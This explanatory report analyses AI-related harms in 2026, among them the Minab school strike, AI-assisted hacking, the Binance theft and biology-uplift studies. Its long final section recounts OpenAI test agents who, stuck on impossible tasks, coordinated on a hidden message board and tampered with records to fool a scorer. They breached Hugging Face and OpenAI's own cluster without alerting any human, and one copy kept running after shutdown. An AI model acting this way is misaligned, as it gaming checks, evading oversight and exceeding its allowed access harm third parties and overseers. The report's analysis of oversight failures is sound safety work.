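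The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed that it had its own entrances, a playground and walls separating it from the compound, as Chennamkulath (2026) recounts in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but the analyst's software was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

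These findings come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The war on Iran involved AI through the Maven Smart System, a targeting program made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield, and proposes ways to attack. Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to reports cited by The Decoder.

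Early accounts played down the role of this technology. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said humans were at fault. Reviewers who had only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. In the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg a more complicated account, which EconoTimes reports. The old record still labelled the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

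Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently, that commanders decide whether to strike, and that the system cannot correct the official database, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because a system can recommend a target without choosing it. But a commander with a long list of targets and little time may have relied mostly on the recommendation.

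Much of this rests on anonymous sources because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October. It is unclear whether Claude or some other part of Maven put the school on the list, and how long anyone spent reviewing the entry. It is also unclear whether officers carried out target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

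The biggest uncertainty is whether the strike would have happened without AI. Outdated records and misidentified targets have killed civilians before. Crootof (2026), in Lawfare, compares Minab to the 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Planners working by hand from the same database could have chosen the school too. But they would have needed hours to make a list that Maven helped produce in minutes, so they might have attacked fewer places that day or spent longer examining each one. Nobody outside the investigation has enough evidence to decide between these possibilities.

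The errors in the two military cases arose at different points. The chatbot introduced the error about the ship, and someone could expose it by checking the cargo documents. At Minab, the error was in the database before any AI used it. A reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against that database would have found that they agreed. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needed independent information, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

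Since the strike, the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. These changes might well have helped before the strike, since the software could have detected the playground. They also create a new risk of errors of omission, because staff may come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a building is military.

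### When do better systems reduce the harm?

A simple formula helps to separate the causes of this kind of harm:

errors acted on = decisions × error rate × share of errors missed

"Decisions" is the number of decisions on which people consult the system, and the error rate is how often its answer is wrong. The last term is the proportion of those wrong answers that nobody catches in time.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system showed pathologists 5,264 predictions about lung tissue. Of these, 120 (2.3%) were wrong. In 12 cases (10% of the errors), adopting the wrong prediction made a pathologist less accurate.

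Invented numbers show what can happen as a system improves:

| System | Decisions | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system that people check closely | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Better system that people seldom check | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 18 |
| The better system, used ten times as often | 10,000 | 2% | 90% | 180 |

The better system makes 20 errors per thousand decisions instead of 100, but people catch only 2 of them instead of 80. Uncaught errors therefore fall only from 20 to 18 per thousand, so the harm barely decreases, and wider use then multiplies it by ten.

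People have an economic reason to check a more accurate system less. A reviewer has to examine ten answers on average to find one mistake when the error rate is 10%, and 50 when it is 2%. Finding each mistake then takes five times as much work, so an institution that wants to save money will be tempted to cut the checking.

It is unclear whether the share of missed errors rises as high as 90%. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that more convincing answers make errors harder to resist, but the other experiments don't show this pattern when compared with each other. The lung system was wrong far less often than the fictitious mammogram reader, yet the pathologists seem to have resisted its errors much better than the radiologists resisted the mammogram reader's. The tasks and measures differ too much for that comparison to be conclusive, and none of these experiments followed the same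 people for years while their system improved.

The formula does limit how much of a gain in accuracy carelessness can undo. In the first row of the table, people act on an error in 2% of all decisions. A system that is wrong less than 2% of the time will bring that figure down even if nobody checks its answers, as long as people don't use it for more decisions.

AI use is likely to grow, though. The Jerusalem Post reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to give the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to the best American AI models. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. If the number of reports and targets grows much faster than the number of people who can review them, each review gets shorter, and reviewers miss a larger share of errors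 as the number of decisions rises.

The formula includes only the machine's errors, but people also make many of their own. A reviewer who always overruled the machine would avoid its errors but lose all its correct answers. CORA led doctors into 23 new mistakes and helped them correct 110, so refusing to use it would have left more wrong answers in total. Even with CORA's help, when the doctors were wrong and it was right, they rejected its answer about 36% of the time. In two randomised trials that *AI Consilium* reviews, doctors working with an AI system did not reliably do better than the system alone.

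The total number of mistakes depends partly on whether a system takes over decisions that people were already making or adds new ones. A hospital sees roughly the same patients with or without AI, so a system that makes fewer mistakes than the doctors should reduce the total, as long as the doctors use it sensibly. Robodebt sent letters to hundreds of thousands of people whose files nobody would otherwise have opened, so every false debt it claimed was an additional mistake. Faster targeting can also add mistakes if it leads an army to strike places that its planners would never have had time to consider.

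The number of wrong answers people act on is the number of decisions, times the system's error rate, times the share of errors people miss. A better system reduces this total when its error rate falls by a larger factor than the product of the other two rises. If the error rate falls to a fifth while use doubles and people miss twice the share of errors, the total falls by a fifth. If use instead grows tenfold and people check as well as before, the total doubles. The severity of each error also matters, because a misread mammogram and a mistaken missile strike each add one to this total. For decisions like the one at Minab, an operator can limit the number of targets to what its staff can check and give the staff evidence from sources other than the system.

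## How much harm do people do with AI on purpose?

Criminals and repressive governments want to cause harm, or want something they can get only by causing it, so an AI system that works better makes them more dangerous. The doctors and officers who acted on a machine's wrong answers, by contrast, wanted correct ones.

To measure how much AI adds to deliberate harm, researchers have to compare what people do with it to what the same people would have done without it. A thief who writes a convincing email with a chatbot might have stolen the same money with a clumsier email, so blaming AI for the whole theft would exaggerate its role. But AI does add harm when a theft is worth attempting only because AI made it easier.

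### Cyberattacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to the agency, attackers use frameworks, which are programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it attack a target step by step. Security professionals designed these frameworks for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. Criminals combine them with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

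The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. But the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failed attempts at once and cost little to run. They can find a forgotten digital key in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Good ordinary security could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

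*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the human did little beyond choosing the victim and asking an AI agent to find a way in. The attacker didn't tell the agent which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a database through something like a search box. Hackers have used such flaws for decades, so the AI contributed labour, and perhaps skill the attacker didn't have, rather than a new method. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who described the case, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

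On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of "largely automated cyberattacks" on governments, police forces and other critical organisations around the world since at least October. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Its main example is Artex, a free framework for testing security. Attackers were abusing Artex within weeks of its release in July, but people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Artex disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after October 8. Some of the panels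 belong to researchers and companies testing their own defences.

None of this shows how much damage AI has added. The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in early November experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in flaws that AI was helping to uncover. That is compatible with the marked rise the NCSC described three weeks later, because some attackers may have used AI for break-ins they would otherwise have carried out by hand. The NCSC had already forecast that AI would increase attacks by 2027 on systems without the latest security fixes.

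The reassuring part of the NCSC's account may not last, since it describes attacks that exploit known weaknesses, mostly with cheap tools. On December 1, the agency published a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, and nobody had planted a flaw in the test for them to find. Installing every available fix offers little protection against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. The agency therefore also advises organisations to connect fewer of their systems to the internet.

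### The Binance theft

The largest theft of autumn 2026 is poor evidence of how much AI adds to deliberate harm. On October 29, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies involvement.

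Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises Binance's own account. In June, an employee on the company's cryptocurrency wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team. In September, an engineer looking for another job interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code from it. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they spent nearly four hours moving the money. Binance says about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets have been frozen.

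Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed about this case. He argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords were all classic methods and that "none of it required a model." The only new element was that the victim had an AI tool the hackers could use.

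Roberts (2026) published *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* the day before Binance published its account. Roberts saw no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence of this, because an ordinary script can also make thousands of transfers quickly.

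Segal's reading fits the published facts best. The internal tool helped the hackers reach two more computers, but Binance's account doesn't make clear what the tool did or whether they could have managed without it. The FBI's December warning describes an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or invoice, and the company's AI system reads them and carries them out. If something similar happened at Binance, the remedy was to limit what the tool could do without a person's approval. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the full $6.3 billion as harm from AI.

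### Fraud

Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password, allow a cleaner comparison. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people. Of those who received generic spam, 12% clicked the link. Of those who received an email that a human expert had tailored to them after looking them up online, 54% clicked. The rate was also 54% when AI did the research and writing, and 56% when a person checked and improved the AI's work.

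The groups were small, so the true rates could differ by quite a lot. But the experiment suggests that by 2024 AI was as persuasive as experts at this task, though not more so. Its advantage for a criminal is that it's cheaper. Researching one person by hand takes so long that it's worthwhile mainly when the victim is rich or has access to something valuable. If a program can do the research for pennies, almost anyone becomes a worthwhile target.

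AI sometimes gives criminals a new method. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fraudsters had stolen similar sums before with forged emails from the boss, but an employee who doubted such an email could once have checked it by asking for a video call.

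In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported to it that year. The AI total leaves out victims who never realised AI was involved and includes frauds that would have worked without AI, so nobody knows whether it overstates or understates the losses AI caused.

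### Biological weapons

The evidence on AI and biological weapons comes mostly from experiments. People fear that a single attack could kill a great many people, and the main question is whether AI could help someone without training do what now takes an expert.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025.

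AI made no clear difference. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

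Anthropic got a more worrying result when it asked people only for a written plan. In a trial described in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out serious danger and released the model with stricter protections. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same with new models in 2025.

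The two results are compatible. A model can fill the gaps in a plan, but a novice still has to notice that a cell culture looks wrong and know what to do about it. That obstacle seems to have protected the public from amateurs in 2025. It protects less against people with laboratory training, whom neither study was designed to test. Both studies are good evidence about 2025, but they are weak evidence about December 2026 because the models they used are well over a year old and much less capable than those now available.

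### Misuse by those in power

A government can buy AI openly, order its employees to use it and change the laws that would stop it.

The best-documented example is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records to flag people for investigation. According to leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they call "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

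It is unclear how much of this needed AI. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that police used with the platform and found that some of its checks were simple rules, such as flagging a driver who was not the car's registered owner (*China's Algorithms of Repression*, 2019). Officers then had to visit and question the people on the list. As with Robodebt, a crude system did enormous damage because of how officials used its output, although in Xinjiang the repression was the purpose.

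Language models could do much of the work that surveillance still requires of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million and still couldn't read or listen to everything. A model can read every message a population sends and summarise the suspicious ones. Some people appear to be trying to build such systems. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to watch social media for protests and report them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used it.

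No one has yet used AI to seize power with few human accomplices, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that it could happen. Would-be dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and those people sometimes refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace the people who might refuse. Many alignment researchers are trying to make AI reliably obedient, which would help such a leader unless the systems also had limits on whom they obeyed and which orders they followed. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer could secretly train systems to be loyal to one person, and that a government would then adopt them without knowing whom they served.

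The argument rests on the assumption that AI can run much of an army and a state, which it can't yet do. Rivals with their own AI could also resist. But the assumption becomes more plausible as AI agents take over more work. Armies and ministries also adopt new systems gradually and for ordinary reasons, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

### Are the people behind AI the thing to fear?

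In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the American journalist Franzen (2026) considers it much more likely that people will use AI to harm one another than that an AI will turn on humanity. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could fight a hostile AI with other AI systems of similar power.

Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, goes further, arguing that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own. Hiltzik relies on Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer and colleagues studied three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Each required human action, and the people involved would still have to overcome major obstacles.

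Franzen and Hiltzik are partly worried about different people. Franzen fears people who mean harm, while many of Hiltzik's examples involve companies that carelessly left agents unattended or tested them unsafely. No human ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't count as misuse, however badly OpenAI behaved.

Franzen's first premise is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The people Franzen fears are intelligent too, and their intelligence doesn't stop them from oppressing others. There may be a reason intelligence would make a machine kinder than it makes a dictator, but the premise is unsupported without one. RAND's finding is sounder but narrower, because it concerns extinction, and an attack that fell far short of that could still kill millions. The phrase "requires human action" also doesn't specify how many people an attack would take or how much they would have to know.

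AI can increase the number of organisations a criminal attacks without making the criminal more malicious. Suppose a skilled criminal needs a 40-hour week to break into one organisation by hand. In the same hours, an agent that takes 90 minutes, as in Argentina, could attack 26 organisations, and ten agents could attack 260. The NCSC similarly judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase the speed and scale at which they pursue them.

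In law, a but-for cause is a condition without which a harm would not have happened, and one event can have several. The attacker in Argentina was one, because the agent would not have attacked that organisation unprompted. The agent was another if the attacker lacked the skill or patience to do the work by hand. The unrepaired flaw was also a cause. Anyone who considers only the attacker or only the agent ignores causes that somebody could have removed.

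For misuse, the claim that competent and well-meaning operators would avoid nearly all the harm is true by definition, because well-meaning operators don't attack hospitals. In Argentina, the operator was the attacker. The claim offers no protection, since nobody can make criminals well-meaning. Victims can do more by repairing their systems, and developers can do more by deciding what a model will help with and whether to let anyone download it. Loui says the safeguards on the older open models that many hackers use are easy to get around, sometimes just by starting a new session and asking again. Thousands of Artex control panels appeared after Artex was removed from GitHub, which suggests that a public release is hard to reverse.

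## In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, was the fault OpenAI's or its models'?

No person chose Hugging Face as the target for the AI agents that attacked it in July 2026, unlike in the Argentine case, where a criminal picked the target and an AI agent broke in. But OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards for a test, and its staff had seen related problems weeks earlier. So both people who blame operators and people who fear the systems themselves can cite the attack as evidence.

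Most of the facts come from three accounts. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on August 26, along with a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

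### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions told agents to use only the identified flaw and said that other approaches would fail.

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing was "totally normal".

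Many of the tasks had no proper solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. Wijk and colleagues explain that this was unintentional and happened because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

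About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It gave them all access to Artifactory, a store of software packages on its internal network, so that they could install software. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents could see traces of what other agents were doing in Artifactory.

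### The missed warnings

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. On May 8, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't reach, and it tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI lists several times when its staff saw part of this.

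| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team observed an agent doing both |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Responders to an alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found that agents had gained administrator access, took Artifactory offline and blocked the known flaws |
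| July 7 | Began new ExploitGym tasks | Restarted the tests with a rebuilt Artifactory |

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to defend. The responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage and decided whether to restart the tests did not realize that it existed or understand why it was important.

OpenAI's slowness to act as an operator may also have made the models it developed worse. It trained the research model while the first message board was running. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and grading code and shared data through channels they weren't supposed to use. Training then reinforced the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made similar behaviour more likely in July.

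### The attack

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave text where other agents would see it, and asked them for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

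The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags for every task without breaking into anything. Submitting the flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Some tampered with parts of their own activity records, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

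Their search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face, which hosts data from hacking tests. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, first to read files on its servers and then to run commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part, and about 700 agents took part in all.

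The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and used it as a base. Hugging Face reported no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands, so it had to use a model it could run on its own computers. The attacking agents were running without such filters.

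OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. The agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI discovered this after an alert on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI didn't shut down the research models until July 23, and it found one copy still running on July 29.

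Wijk and colleagues' count of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages covers activity from July 8 to 13 on the second message board, after OpenAI had wiped the first while rebuilding Artifactory. Nguyen and colleagues' timeline mistakenly puts these figures under June 27, which suggests that staff knew of communication on that scale and let it continue. Staff still made a bad decision in June, but they did not knowingly let a 1,200-agent operation continue.

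### Did the agents recognise that the attack was out of bounds?

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. They wrote this in their chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out before acting. A chain of thought is an imperfect guide to what drives a model, but here it often matched what the agents did next. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

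Another agent hesitated to do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent took this as authorisation. OpenAI had trained some of its agents to work together, and one researcher told the investigators that this might explain why agents followed requests from the message board.

At least one agent described what it saw on the board as malicious and refused to take part. OpenAI quotes others that declined, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Even the agents that broke into the company's servers observed a few limits. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system.

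Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

The investigators also used AI to classify why 100 agents joined in the busiest hour, based on their reasoning. Agents could have more than one motive: 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had little time to check these classifications, but the results fit the agents' other activity. Early accounts that the agents simply stole the answers were incomplete, because most agents already had the right answer and were looking for a way to get credit for it.

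Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent with plenty of computing budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to "sacrifice". This is hard to reconcile with Woodward's remark that the system was asked to do something and did it. OpenAI had asked each agent to solve its own task by a specified method, but these agents ignored the method and then gave up the task.

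### How reliable is the investigation?

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the main model and let them quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. METR took no payment, although the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

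Wijk and colleagues also admit to a conflict of interest. They wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They say they still stand by their findings.

The investigators' first few hundred transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity, but the final set of about 1,300 contained more than 90%. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), too much for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't rerun the test under different conditions.

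The largest gap is in what they were allowed to study. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, nearly all about the agents. It left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI responded. Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's management therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are probably true, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but it may not have disclosed all of them.

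### Did OpenAI neglect basic engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the headlines about rogue machines were misleading. She says in an interview excerpted by the institute that "very basic engineering practices" could have "perfectly prevented" the attack.

The facts mostly support this. Saxe suggested an air gap, a physical separation between the test computers and other networks. OpenAI points out that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, but a flaw can't give an agent internet access on a computer that has no connection to the internet. OpenAI could have copied the packages the agents needed onto disconnected machines. Giving each agent a separate copy would also have prevented them from finding one another there. This would have been less convenient and more expensive, but the technique is old and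 well understood.

OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the late-August version would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The July version might not have, since OpenAI had worked on its monitoring in the meantime. An alert would also have helped only if staff acted on it, and on June 27 they had let the test continue.

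OpenAI had a monitor but left it switched off, and it restarted its tests after two alerts. It did not act as a competent operator, and the harm to Hugging Face was avoidable.

"Perfectly" goes too far if it means that ordinary precautions would have made the agents safe. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that an operator's choices affect what a model does. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials. However, so few agents might never have found one another or built up the momentum that drew in the rest.

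Khlaaf also argues that calling the models autonomous lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look "extremely powerful and unstoppable". Nguyen and colleagues share this worry. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

OpenAI's description of the agents as "rogue" could be accurate even though OpenAI may well benefit from the word. Nguyen and colleagues object that a model has no independent intent or knowledge, but misalignment, as defined earlier, requires neither. The agents were misaligned in that sense because they persistently searched for ways around the scorer. Calling them misaligned excuses OpenAI only if a court or regulator treats misalignment as an alternative to negligence.

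### Was it a normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy organisation, takes a more forgiving view in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The title uses a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about "normal accidents" in 1984, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that even flawless management can't prevent every accident in a complex, tightly connected system, because its parts interact in ways nobody planned and trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

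Some of the July events resulted from a combination of factors, none of which looks especially dangerous alone. ExploitGym unintentionally included unsolvable tasks. OpenAI gave agents a shared package store for convenience, trained some of them to cooperate and let some run for days. Together, these factors let hundreds of stuck agents find one another and keep going.

The Foundation compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that was supposed to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The damage led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers and helped organisations respond to later attacks. After July's attack, the Foundation would likewise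 rather build the capacity to respond to escaped agents than ban whole categories of experiments.

Perrow had drawn the harsher conclusion that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation answers that living with an occasional accident can cost less than rebuilding a technology from scratch. That may be true of a break-in that exposed some credentials and code, but the principle is much riskier if a later accident could be far worse. The July break-in can't show how bad the next accident would be.

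The theory also explains less of this case than the title suggests. Perrow was describing accidents that happen despite good management, but OpenAI had watched agents in the same test misuse the same service less than two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody could have predicted the agents' exact route, but an operator that had acted on the June alert wouldn't have needed to. Similarly, Cornell's inquiry into the Morris case found that Morris probably hadn't intended chaos but had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

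### Was it a warning about the systems themselves?

A week after OpenAI admitted its role, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, wrote *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She called it an open secret that AI developers had expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it".

This treats two problems as one: keeping agents from succeeding at an attack and keeping them from attempting one. The later reports show that OpenAI knew how to do much more to keep attacks from succeeding. Toner's pessimism looks justified when it comes to preventing attempts. OpenAI says it had invested heavily in finding and fixing the ways its models cheat, but it still trained a model that attacked another company to improve its chances on a test. It now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, but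 hasn't yet shown how well that works.

Toner also holds the company responsible. US policy concentrated on testing models before release, but OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack. Toner therefore wants outside oversight of how companies use their most advanced systems internally, as already happens at laboratories that handle deadly pathogens.

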